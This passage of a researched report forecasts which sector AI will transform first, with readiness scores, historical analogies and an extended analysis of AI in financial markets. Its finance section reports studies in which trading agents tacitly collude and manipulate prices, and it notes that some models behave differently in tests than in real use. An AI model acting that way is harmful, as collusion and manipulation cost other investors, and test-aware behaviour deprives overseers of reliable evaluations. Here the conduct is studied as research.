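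It is also hard to prove that a system meets a high threshold. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives a formula for how many error-free trials it takes to show that an error rate is below some limit. For the 99.1% threshold, it takes about 335 independent trials at 95% confidence. A software company might run those in an afternoon, but an army can't stage 335 independent battles, and success in simulations may not carry over to combat.

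### When human review pays

People can also check each action before it takes effect. Lonkar works out when this is better than accepting the AI's output immediately. If review costs k and leaves a probability r of error, it pays when

> p < 1 − r − k/L

The right confidence level depends on the task. If k is 10 and r is 2%, review is worthwhile below a success rate of 78% when L is 50, and below 97.9% when L is 10,000.

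This condition doesn't establish whether acting after review is better than not acting. With V at 100, L at 10,000 and both the running cost and the review cost at 10, a reviewed action is worth taking only if the remaining chance of error is below about 0.8%. If a reviewer leaves 2% of actions wrong, it makes more sense not to use the AI for that task.

Review also takes time, and the cost of that delay, D, adds to the cost of review. A D of 5,000 lowers the 97.9% limit to 47.9%. Human review is therefore hardest to justify in fast trading and combat, where a mistake can do great damage.

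Mistakes can also spread from one action to the next, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) covers this case. If mistakes don't spread, the cheapest policy is to review every action when the expected harm from an action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and none otherwise. If they do spread, reviewing only some actions can be cheaper. In one example where the expected harm is a third of the review cost, the cheapest policy leaves 78% of actions unreviewed.

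### Scoring the four sectors

The table combines the five groups with the three extra factors. A score of 5 means the factor strongly favours early routine use in peacetime, and 1 means it strongly holds the sector back. All the scores are judgements, and another careful forecaster could easily differ by a point on many of them.

| Factor | Finance | Military | Consumers | Enterprise | Main reasons |
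|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technological readiness | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | Much trading is already electronic, and consumers need only a phone. Many firms have old IT. Combat systems also need sensors, secure networks and weapons. |
| Workforce | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | Trading firms can hire specialists, and consumers have no staff to retrain. Firms vary widely, and armed forces are hierarchical. |
| Investment, apart from computing power | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Businesses provide the most AI revenue, followed by consumers. The figures for trading and combat are too poor to justify a high or low score. |
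| Markets and competition | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 | Traders compete constantly. Armies do too, but peace rarely tests them. |
| Regulation | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | Regulators watch trading closely. Armed forces face the laws of war and slow purchasing. Most chatbot and office uses need no approval. |
| Ease of checking | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Software tests are quick. Trading results are noisy, users often can't check facts, and combat allows few realistic trials. |
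| Error cost | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | Most office and consumer mistakes are small or reversible. Trading losses can grow within minutes, and mistakes in combat can kill. |
| Willingness to pay for computing power | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | Trading firms sign very large deals. Governments can afford to, firms vary, and most consumers pay nothing. |
| Total | 29 | 19 | 28 | 30 | |

Enterprise is slightly ahead of finance and consumers, but a gap of one or two points is too small to mean much. Enterprise's middling scores for technology and workforce reflect how limited most business use still is. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of American firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions. Enterprise scores better for checking and error cost, which fits the finding in *The OECD AI exposure measure* that current AI is closest to the abilities needed for routine information processing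 and administrative work. AI is furthest from the abilities needed for jobs that involve contextual judgement and responsibility, which counts against using it in military command.

The military scores are the least certain because so much of the evidence is secret. Raising each score by one point would give the military 27 points and leave it last. Raising each by two points, with 5 as the maximum, would give it 34 and put it first.

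### Changing one weight

The totals give every factor the same weight, which is also a judgement. If a forecaster expects the shortage of computing power to get worse and doubles the weight of that factor, finance overtakes enterprise by 34 points to 33. If the forecaster expects the shortage to end and drops the factor, enterprise and consumers tie at 27, and finance falls to 24.

The ranking also changes with the weight given to regulation. Doubling that weight keeps enterprise first but moves consumers ahead of finance. Leaving regulation out of the score puts finance first, with 27 points to enterprise's 26.

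No choice of weights can put the military first with these scores. On every factor, the average of the finance and enterprise scores is at least as high as the military score, so at least one of those two sectors always matches or beats the military's total. A major war would change the scores, because waiting would do much more harm and competition would be much fiercer. But even raising the military's scores for error cost and competition to 5 gives it only 25 points.

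*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) is a good model for a more thorough estimate. It scores industries under a documented procedure, so that other analysts using the same data should come within half a point of its scores, and varies the weights at random to see whether the results hold up. It sensibly treats weights as trade-offs between factors. If computing power has twice the weight of regulation, one extra point on computing power makes up for losing two on regulation.

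### What RAND and the OECD found

Two sector studies provide a partial check on the table. *Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Sectoral Transformation* (Buenaventura, Shenk and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, assessed how capable AI systems were in health care, financial services, climate and energy, and transport. Most systems in finance were at the lower levels of the study's scale, but some in trading and investment, risk management and customer service were beginning to show higher capabilities.

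The OECD measured how involved industries are with AI by looking at job advertisements for AI skills, AI patents, the exposure of the industry's tasks to AI, and the share of firms using it. IT services, media and telecommunications ranked highly on all four. The OECD also found that digitally advanced industries don't always lead in AI. Makers of transport equipment, for instance, are highly digital but have relatively few AI patents and low exposure. This is a reason to be careful with the digital maturity factor in the Convergence framework.

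The RAND study gives some support to the idea that trading will adopt advanced AI early, while the OECD results point to information businesses within enterprise. Both can be right, because an industry can use AI widely without using it for anything very advanced. RAND's approach is better for spotting unusual systems early, and the OECD's is better for comparing many industries on the same scale.

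Neither study compares combat or private consumer use with the other sectors, so the scores for those two have less support. Both studies are also fairly old. The OECD published its underlying paper, *A sectoral taxonomy of AI intensity*, in December 2024, and RAND published its study in September 2025, shortly before spending on coding agents surged.

### Where a checklist can go wrong

Adding up scores assumes that each factor works separately, and they often don't. *AI, human capital and productivity* (Calvino, 2026), a set of slides on the OECD's research, presents survey data from 15 countries. Firms that used AI tended to be more productive, but the advantage remained significant in only two countries after the analysis controlled for the firms' skills and other technology. Good data may be of little use to a firm without staff who can work with it, yet the table would give that firm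 full marks for its data.

A sector can also have a high total despite a fatal weakness. Lonkar proves that a weighted average can rank one system above another that does better on the most important factor. Multiplying the scores instead would let a single very low score pull down the whole result. Here that leaves the order unchanged but widens the gaps, with enterprise's multiplied score 1.6 times that of finance and 2.8 times that of consumers. A forecaster could also set a minimum for critical factors, but would then have to decide whether an army at war would respect it.

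It is also uncertain whether some factors speed up or slow adoption. Hodak and colleagues treat AI-specific regulation as slowing adoption at first, but accept that it can bring clarity in the long run. A trading firm that knows which records and controls will satisfy its regulator may deploy a system it would otherwise have kept in testing. If clear rules raised finance's regulation score from 2 to 4, finance would have 31 points and overtake enterprise.

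The most serious objection is that a checklist can't be used to predict a sudden new capability. It describes conditions before the change, and a large enough jump in reliability could make some of them irrelevant. The threshold rule can at least help identify the work most likely to be affected. Suppose AI's success rate on some kind of task jumps from 90% to 99%, with V still at 100 and c at 10. Where L is 50, the agent was already worth using without checks, and where L is 10,000, it still falls just short. Where L is 1,000, the threshold is about 91.8%, so the jump makes unchecked use worthwhile for the first time. A forecaster who expects rapid progress should therefore pay particular attention to work with moderate error costs, which is common in enterprise and in some kinds of trading.

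## Check the estimate against earlier technologies

The readiness scores put enterprise, finance and consumers close together and the military well behind. Earlier technologies are a rough check on that order, as long as we distinguish the first sector to buy a technology from the first sector it transformed, even narrowly, because the two were often different.

### Computers

The US Army paid for the first general-purpose electronic computer, ENIAC. It signed the contract in June 1943 because it wanted to produce artillery firing tables faster, and the cost grew from $61,700 to $486,804, according to *ENIAC* by the Army historian Moye (1996). ENIAC could calculate a 60-second shell trajectory in 30 seconds, while a person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours. But the Army didn't dedicate the machine until February 1946, after the war had ended.

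ENIAC's builders had more influence through the design of their next machine than through ENIAC itself, which nobody copied. Moye says the later design spread through a paper by the mathematician John von Neumann and a series of 48 lectures in 1946. Cambridge University used it for its EDSAC computer, and the British catering firm J. Lyons modelled its own computer, LEO, on EDSAC. In 1951 LEO started calculating the cost of ingredients for bread and cakes. It isn't clear that Lyons gained much, since its clerks were already very efficient.

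Bank of America went much further with ERMA, a bookkeeping computer that read magnetic ink on cheques. SRI's *75 Years of Innovation* says that ERMA was handling 50,000 accounts a day when it became operational in September 1959. Spicer's *ERMA Can Do It!* (2023) calls it the earliest large-scale use of computers in business, and Pantelidou's *ERMA* says it replaced 2,500 bookkeepers, mostly women. ERMA counts as enterprise rather than finance because the overlap rule puts bookkeeping under enterprise. Traders had to wait until 1971 for Nasdaq's electronic price quotes.

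Consumers were the last of the four sectors to get computers. Ready-made home computers went on sale in 1977, and the Census Bureau found that 8% of American households had a computer in 1984 and 51% had one in 2000.

### The internet, satellite navigation and drones

The internet grew out of ARPANET, a network that was funded by the Pentagon's research agency and carried its first message in 1969. For two decades most of its users were researchers. The web opened to the public in 1991, and about half of American adults were online by 2000. Households, shops and publishers changed at about the same time, so the internet counts as a tie between consumers and enterprise.

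Satellite navigation is the strongest example of the military going first. The US Navy's Transit system was guiding missile submarines by 1964, and the first satellite of its successor, GPS, went up in 1978. Surveyors used GPS early, but the first large change came in war, when American troops used it to cross the Iraqi desert in 1991. Many of them used civilian receivers because the Army didn't have enough of its own. Until May 2000 the US government deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, so policy helped decide which sector changed first.

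Small drones went the other way, from consumers to the military. Armies had flown small unmanned aircraft for decades, but the cheap four-rotor camera drone was a consumer product, sold by the French company Parrot from 2010 and the Chinese company DJI from 2013. Islamic State was dropping explosives from such drones by 2016. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, both sides used them in huge numbers and began making their own versions.

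| Technology | First major buyer | First sector clearly changed |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | US Army, 1943 | Enterprise, from 1959 |
| Internet | Pentagon, 1969 | Consumers and enterprise, late 1990s |
| Satellite navigation | US Navy, by 1964 | Military, 1991 |
| Cheap small drones | Consumers, from 2010 | Military, from 2022 |

The last column involves some judgement. For example, the military could arguably be listed for computers too, because the US Air Force began running a computerised air defence network in 1958. Still, the first buyer is a poor guide to which sector changes first. The military bought first in three cases but changed first in only one of them.

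### Why the gains came decades late

Even when a technology reaches the right sector, it can take decades to raise output. The economic historian Paul David explained this delay by comparing computers with electric motors in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He defended the comparison in *Understanding Digital Technology’s Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000).

Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in 1881. At the end of that decade, electric motors still provided less than 0.5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They provided roughly 5% in 1899 and passed 50% only around 1920.

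Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how factories changed in the meantime. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to rows of machines below. The first factories to electrify replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor, and finally each machine. Only then could managers get rid of the shafts and arrange the machines to suit the work. In Devine's figures, manufacturing output per hour rose 28% between 1899 and 1919, then 72% in the next ten years.

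David adds that a cost-saving technology contributes most to productivity growth after it has passed 50% adoption. A simple version of the argument supposes that a share s of production uses the new method, which cuts unit costs by a fraction k. Average cost is then 1 − ks, and if s is rising at a rate s′, productivity grows at the rate

> ks′/(1 − ks)

If adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve, s′ is greatest when s is 50%. Productivity growth peaks a little later because the denominator is still shrinking at that point. If the new method halves costs, the peak comes at about 59% adoption. Between a fifth and a third of American business uses AI, depending on how one counts, so modest productivity figures are roughly what we would expect from this model.

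Computers seemed to follow the same pattern. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replies that it was too early to expect much, because computers provided only 4.9% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. Productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s but faded about ten years later.

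The evidence on electricity's effect on productivity is mixed. A five-country study by Ristuccia and Solomou questions whether electrification raised manufacturing productivity much, while later research using patents found a general boost. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, compare America with Britain and find that some features of electrification were particular to America. David warns against using the dynamo to predict the timing of later technologies, which depends on decisions people haven't yet made.

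### Spreading a technology versus inventing it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applies similar reasoning to competition between great powers. Most theories of how technology affects their rise and fall focus on the moment of invention, according to the Elliott School's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which introduces Ding's book of the same name. Ding argues that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy gains the most. Such a technology makes many industries somewhat more productive, so a country with excellent laboratories still misses most of the benefit if its firms are technologically backward.

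Ding's cases come from three industrial revolutions. Britain had an early lead in steam power but later lost ground to the United States and Germany, and the United States did better than Japan at spreading computers. In an interview with UBS, Ding calls the computer contest the closest parallel to AI. On this view, having many people with good enough engineering skills matters most. For AI, these might be people who can adapt an open model to a company's data and show how it would fit into the company's work.

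The theory ranks countries, not sectors, and it rests on few cases. But it suggests watching ordinary firms more closely than the first impressive user. Ding recommends tracking job advertisements and the amount of text that models process, and would ignore surveys in which 90% of firms say they are "using AI". The Census Bureau's surveys are still worth considering, since they find much lower rates. Anthropic's consumption revenue is close to the kind of evidence Ding recommends.

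### How electricity reached armies

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) extends the argument to war. It argues that a general-purpose technology changes armed forces through many separate uses, only after a long delay, and partly by making the civilian economy better at producing weapons. Such a technology should therefore favour armed forces that can draw on strong civilian industry.

Electricity fits the estimate well. Navies used it for searchlights, radio, and firing guns together from a central point. The British navy introduced electric firing in the early 1870s, but only about half its battle fleet had centrally directed firing by 1914. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Electrified factories also helped Britain go from 154 military aircraft in 1914 to making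 30,000 a year by the end of the war.

The comparison between Russia and Britain is the best evidence for the role of civilian industry. Russia's military pioneered radio jamming in 1904, trained its own specialists and was the country's largest buyer of electricity. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and depended on foreign parts. In 1914 its army had so little equipment and training for secure communications that the Germans could read its marching orders before the Battle of Tannenberg, where about 100,000 Russians were captured.

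Russia was generally a poorer country, which could explain all of this. To test that, Ding and Dafoe compare the two countries on submarines, a much narrower technology, and find Russia far closer to Britain. The test is clever but covers only two countries and two technologies. Submarines also spread quickly. The first modern one entered the US Navy in 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial fleets by 1913.

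This distinction helps explain the table. Satellite navigation and small drones each met a specific, urgent military need, while civilians had far more uses for computers and the internet. A narrow AI product, such as a drone that finds its own target, might therefore spread through armies in a few years even if AI takes decades to change everything else they do. The readiness table gave the military a single score, which hides that possibility.

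Ding and Dafoe calculate that AI's largest military effects could take until around the 2050s if AI follows the timetable of electricity. They accept that such delays may be getting shorter. Electricity had early military successes, such as Russia's radio jamming, before its largest effects, so AI's use in current wars doesn't refute their estimate.

### Language models started with the public

Language models took a different route from most of these technologies. OpenAI had sold access to software developers since 2020, and GitHub's coding assistant went on general sale in June 2022, so some businesses had them first. But most people and firms first encountered language models through ChatGPT, a free consumer product released in November 2022. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil three years later.

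The first AI systems didn't need a military buyer, and as far as anyone knows, no government has kept a better version for itself. Small drones are the closest precedent, and the sector with the most early drone users wasn't the one that drones changed most.

### Does the comparison still hold?

AI differs from the older technologies in at least three ways that could speed up its spread.

AI software travels over networks that already exist, so people needed only a web browser to use ChatGPT, whereas electricity required new power stations, wires and motors. That removes much of the delay in reaching users, but the factories David studied still took years to rearrange their work after they had motors. Armed forces also keep their most important systems on closed networks, so they gain less from existing networks than consumers do.

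A bank, a shopper and an army can also use roughly the same language model in the same month, and all benefit when it improves, whereas the Army paid for ENIAC to do its own calculations. Gaps between sectors therefore depend more on rules, organisation and the harm errors cause than on who paid for the invention, which supports using a readiness table.

The biggest difference is that AI can help with its own adoption. People had to redesign factories to suit electric motors, but a coding agent can itself rewrite the old software that stops a firm from using it. The work that AI can't speed up limits how much this helps. If AI made half of the work of adoption ten times faster and the rest no faster, a 40-year process would still take 22 years. The slow half might include retraining, legal approval and disputes over authority like the one in the US Navy. If AI could do nearly all of that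 work too, the historical timetable would no longer be a useful guide.

The historical dates are therefore a poor guide to how long AI will take. There will probably still be a gap between first use and measurable results, though it may be much shorter. The military will probably still depend on civilian industry, since the Pentagon is already buying commercial models. Both patterns support the readiness table's low ranking of the military for broad use, but neither helps much in choosing between enterprise, consumers and finance.

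Four cases are also too few for a precise estimate. A forecaster with no initial preference among the sectors can add one imaginary win for each sector to the four real cases. The military won two of the real cases, so its chance of being first next time is (2 + 1)/(4 + 4), or 37.5%, with a 90% range of about 13% to 66%. That range is too narrow because it treats the cases as independent, when the internet and GPS both relied on computers and Pentagon money.

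The result also depends on which technologies the list includes. Finance won none of the four, which gives it a 12.5% chance. Paul Julius Reuter was sending stock prices between London and Paris by undersea telegraph in 1851, and adding the telegraph as a win for finance would raise that to 22%.

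## Work through the case where finance comes first

Finance won none of the four historical cases, but it scored within a point of the leader in the readiness table. A trader can also make money from a better prediction the same day, without having to redesign a factory. If AI changes trading and investment first, the size of the change will depend on how much a better prediction earns before the advantage disappears.

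### How better prediction makes money

A trader can profit from predicting share prices only slightly better than chance if they can do it often. Suppose a system is right 51% of the time and each bet wins or loses $1. Each bet earns 2 cents on average, which is small compared with the $1 at stake. After 10,000 independent bets, the expected profit is $200 and the standard deviation is about $100, so the chance of losing money overall is about 2%. AI could help by making each prediction more accurate or by finding more independent bets, for example by reading every company's filings as they appear.

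The profit attracts rivals, who look for the same patterns, and their trades push prices toward the predicted level. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that this process can't finish. If prices reflected all information, nobody could earn anything by gathering it, so people would stop, and prices would no longer reflect it. Prices therefore stay wrong by just enough to pay for the research. If AI makes research cheaper, prices should become more accurate and the reward for research should shrink. A firm then keeps its advantage only if its costs stay below its rivals' or its methods stay secret.

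### The best order size

Even a trader with no rivals faces market impact, the movement of a price against a trader caused by the trader's own orders. Studies of many markets find that impact grows roughly with the square root of the order's size. Let W be the value traded in a day, s the daily volatility (the typical size of a one-day price move) and Q the size of the order. The order then moves the price by about s√(Q/W). If the trader's edge, meaning the price move the trader correctly expects, is a, the profit is

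> Q(a − s√(Q/W))

A bigger order earns the edge on more shares but pays a worse price for all of them. The profit is greatest when

> Q = W(2a/3s)²

At the most profitable order size, price impact uses up two-thirds of the edge and the trader keeps a third. With an edge of 0.5% and volatility of 2%, that size is 2.8% of the day's volume. For a share with $1 billion of daily trading, the order is about $28 million and the profit is about $46,000.

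Doubling the edge to 1% makes the best order four times as large and doubles the profit on each dollar, so total profit rises eightfold, to about $370,000. A modest lead in prediction can therefore be very profitable until others respond. The formula assumes that the trader pays the full impact on the whole order. If the early parts cost less, so that the average cost is two-thirds of the final impact, the best order is 6.25% of volume. The trader still keeps a third of the edge, and doubling the edge still raises profit eightfold.

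Suppose N traders have the same prediction, and each picks the best order size given what the others are doing. Each keeps 1/(2N + 1) of the edge. With ten traders that is 1/21, and the combined profit on the $1 billion share falls from about $46,000 for a single trader to $13,500, or $1,350 each. Prices become more accurate, because the traders push the price 95% of the way to where it is going instead of 67%. If the ten formed a cartel, trading as one and sharing the proceeds, each would earn about $4,600, more than three times as much, at the expense of everyone else in the market.

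### AI traders in a simulated market

People find it hard to keep a cartel going without talking to each other, and competition authorities look for evidence that they talked. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether trading algorithms could sustain collusion without communicating.

The simulated market has a few speculators who receive private information about what an asset is worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random. A group of slower investors ignores news and buys more when the price is low. A market maker, the dealer who takes the other side of trades, sees the total flow of orders and sets a price that balances pricing errors against the cost of holding unsold assets. Each round has a new asset, whose value is revealed at the end, but the speculators are the same in every round.

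Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with programs that use Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from every order size in every situation. A situation consists of the last price, the last asset's true value and the current asset's value. After each round, the program updates one entry:

> new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just made + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

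Here α is the weight on new experience and ρ is the weight on future profit. With α at 0.1, ρ at 0.95, an old estimate of 10, a profit of 4 and a best next estimate of 12, the new estimate is 10.54. The programs choose many orders at random at first, then gradually switch to those with the highest estimates. They have no information about who else is trading.

The programs still earned more than competition would allow. When there was little random trading and many slow investors, they did this through price triggers. Large orders looked best early on, while rivals were still acting at random, but once every program placed them, profits fell towards the competitive level. Occasional experiments then showed that small orders earned more after rounds in which the price had reacted only moderately to the asset's value. Small orders also kept the next reaction moderate, so the habit reinforced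 itself. After a strong reaction, all the programs went back to large orders for a while and their profits fell, which in effect punished any program that traded too much. This works only if the price reveals excessive trading, which it can't when random trading is heavy.

With heavy random trading, the programs reached a similar result through a flaw in how they learn. Large orders have the most variable results. If bad luck makes a large order lose money, the program lowers its estimate of that order's profit and stops placing it, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If good luck makes the order profitable, the program keeps placing it until the average comes back down. Because only bad luck has a lasting effect, all the programs drift towards small orders. Dou and colleagues call the price triggers "artificial intelligence" and the learning flaw "artificial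 stupidity".

*AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein's summary of this research, reports that the programs collude at low and high levels of noise but not in between. In an earlier version of their paper, Dou and colleagues found that the extra profit came mainly from slow investors under price triggers and from noise traders under the learning flaw. More noise weakened the price triggers but strengthened the learning flaw, so a regulator who made prices harder to read to break up collusion based on price triggers could worsen the collusion caused by the learning flaw.

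### Price manipulation

Goldstein describes a second paper with Dou and Ji, on programs that can plan. Simple Q-learning only reacts to past results, while these programs have extra structure that helps them predict what comes next. When an asset's true value rises, they buy together and push the price above that value, then sell as the price comes back down. They profit from momentum traders, who buy because the price is rising. As in the first paper, the programs never communicate.

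The planning programs are more worrying for financial stability because they make prices swing further than the news justifies. The cartel in the first paper makes prices less informative and markets less liquid, so it is harder to trade without moving the price.

### Would it happen in real markets?

Goldstein argues that external validity, or whether laboratory results hold outside the laboratory, is little concern here. People may behave differently in an experiment than in the real world, but AI agents "do not know the difference between the two". The argument is reasonable for a Q-learning table but weaker for language models. In *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, refers to evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use.

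Even if the agents behave the same way, the market around them may be different. The earlier version of the paper calls the work qualitative and a proof of concept, and all its speculators use the same algorithm with the same settings. Using the same algorithm made a large difference in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), an experiment on setting product prices. Two patient language-model agents reached lasting collusion after an average of 195 rounds, but a language-model agent paired with a Q-learning agent never did. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) adds that most such experiments use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that firms commonly use it to set prices.

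Learning also takes time. If a program needs 100,000 rounds to settle on a strategy, it will take about four trading days at one round a second, but about 400 years at one round a day. Collusion by trial and error is therefore much more plausible in high-frequency trading than in long-term investment, unless the programs learn in a simulator first.

Dou and colleagues answer the point about identical algorithms by arguing that a firm gains little from a better one, because its rivals would upgrade too and everyone's profits would vanish. Firms may therefore settle on similar, basic algorithms. But trading firms don't seem to behave this way. Jane Street has committed about $19 billion to computing power across two deals, and the eightfold gain from a doubled edge gives firms a strong reason to seek better algorithms. Firms' algorithms could more easily end up similar because they come from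 the same suppliers. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that agents running on the same model may make the same mistakes.

The word "collusion" is also in dispute. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be a secret agreement when the Wharton paper denies any agreement, communication or intent. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) quotes a definition that requires a scheme of rewards and punishments. The price triggers count as collusion under that definition, but the learning flaw doesn't. Brown has a fair point about the word, but an investor who gets a worse price loses the same amount whether or not it counts as collusion.

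The experiments are good evidence that banning communication wouldn't guarantee competition between AI traders, but we can't reliably estimate from them how often collusion would happen, because nobody outside the firms knows which algorithms the firms use.

### Liquidity and runs

Better prediction can reduce liquidity even without collusion. Suppose an asset will turn out to be worth $1 more or $1 less than its current value, and a tenth of orders come from traders who know which. A market maker trading at the current value would lose $1 on each of those orders, so to break even it has to sell to everyone at 10 cents above that value and buy at 10 cents below. If AI raises the informed share to a fifth, the charge doubles to 20 cents. This is a textbook result that nobody has measured for AI agents, but it is one way AI could discourage market makers from offering to trade.

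AI agents could also speed up runs on investment funds. Suppose 100 investors each own $1 of a fund's assets, and 30 of them ask for their money on the same day, forcing the fund to sell quickly at a 10% discount. To raise $30, it sells assets worth $33.33, which leaves $66.67 for the other 70 investors, or about 95 cents each. Investors who leave early therefore get more, and an agent that watches the fund all day will notice trouble sooner than a person would. Some funds reduce this advantage by charging departing investors for the costs of the sale.

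The Bank of England similarly warned in its November assessment that autonomous systems could move deposits and investments faster, leaving institutions and regulators less time to respond (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). This could happen even if every system did what its owner intended.

Crowded trades are already a problem without AI agents. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes hedge funds using borrowed money to pursue similar strategies in many countries' government bonds. Some apparently helped push up French borrowing costs when they cut their positions. Agents built on the same few models could make crowding more common, though that is an inference.

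### The 2010 flash crash

The best historical case is the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. According to a report by the US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, a fund company began selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2:32 p.m. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

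High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and then passed them back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their holdings grew by only about 200. The selling program set its pace by trading volume, so this extra trading made it sell faster. The futures price fell more than 5% in under five minutes. Then the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, buyers returned, and the price began to recover. In the share market, many firms had stopped offering realistic prices, and some shares traded for a penny.

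The square-root rule would have predicted a much smaller fall, of about 0.3%, given that the order was about 3.4% of a normal day's volume in that contract and daily volatility was 1.5%. The rule holds only while other people are still willing to trade. A firm that trained an AI trader on ordinary days could also underestimate how far its orders would move prices when others stop trading.

None of these programs was intelligent in the modern sense. They followed simple rules that interacted badly, and a London trader who later pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders may have made things worse. Smarter agents might recognise a false panic and buy, making a crash less likely, or they might all leave the market at once. The 2010 case doesn't show which is more likely, but it does show that a short pause in trading can stop a crash.

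### What trading firms do now

Finance firms use AI agents widely but rarely let them trade. Breeden said in June 2026 that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, though this could change quickly.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, published a survey in October. Of the firms that answered in full, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, Business Quarter reports. Some 46% had agents that could act within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% expected agents to carry out high-impact actions such as executing trades, even counting their future plans.

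That last figure probably makes trading look further behind than it is, because the survey covered financial services in general, and many banks and insurers do little trading that an agent could take over. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) also says that only 105 of the 196 firms gave full answers and that the results don't represent the whole sector. The Cambridge survey is just as broad, so it can't correct this impression of trading.

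Traders doubt that AI agents will replace them soon. In *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, Risk.net, November 2026), they cite the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. They know the work well, but they also have an obvious interest in the answer. Relationships matter most in markets where people negotiate large trades directly, and much less on an electronic exchange.

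Older algorithms already do much of the trading in fast markets, and some of them now learn. Dou and colleagues mention that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning. So finance could change rapidly even if agents that resemble human traders start slowly, because machine learning could keep spreading inside automated systems that nobody calls agents.

Public trading contests so far provide little evidence of how well AI can trade. In Alpha Arena, which the company Nof1 ran in late 2025, six language models each had $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency derivatives for about two and a half weeks. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22%, OpenAI's GPT-5 lost more than 60%, and four of the six lost money. Those models are now out of date, and because they traded with borrowed money for such a short time, luck could explain most of the ranking. A useful test of the 2026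 models would need many more independent trades, realistic costs and rules fixed in advance.

### What regulators propose

British officials have become more worried over the past two years. Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, gave an early warning in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024). Global Trading's article of the same name reports that Hall was concerned that "deep trading agents" might collude undetected or worsen volatility, and that he said heads of trading would be held responsible if anything went wrong. In October 2025, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons, 2025) reported Hall as saying that AI in markets posed no systemic risk at that time. By November 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that he was warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify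 volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

Officials disagree more about the remedy. Breeden said existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a person can't realistically check everything an agent does. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* described this as a possible change of policy, after the Bank had insisted for years that its existing framework was enough. But according to Legal 500, Hall didn't ask for new rules in November and instead stressed governance, transparency and accountability. The FCA isn't asking for new powers yet either.

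Breeden's most specific suggestion is to explore guardrails that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. These would be similar to circuit breakers, which pause trading automatically, or kill switches, which shut a system down. American exchanges already halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, and again if it falls 13%, unless it is late in the day. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

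Pausing trading for everyone is fairly simple. Stopping only AI agents is harder, because the regulator has to know which orders come from them, and because some of them may be the main buyers left in a falling market. Neither measure would do much about collusion, because programs that all trade cautiously produce calm prices, which wouldn't trigger a halt. To detect collusion, a regulator would probably need the firms' algorithms, or records detailed enough to test them in a simulated market.

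The Bank is already experimenting with simulations. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. In Project Logos, the Bank is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. The three institutions place language-model agents in a simulated market as portfolio managers and study which features of their design lead to herding. Breeden gave no results in June, and Business Quarter's account of the November assessment includes none. Language models resemble the agents firms are now buying more closely than Q-learning tables do, so the results could be more informative than those of Dou and colleagues, though they would still depend on how realistic the simulated market is.

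The Financial Stability Board, which co-ordinates financial regulators internationally, called in June for tighter safeguards on AI agents. Its 12 practices for responsible adoption cover management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. Most of these are for each firm to carry out on its own. They would help with a rogue agent, but collusion and herding can arise between firms even when each firm's internal controls are working well.

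### Wealth, states, trust and jobs

There is much less evidence about effects outside the markets, and most of what can be said is inference.

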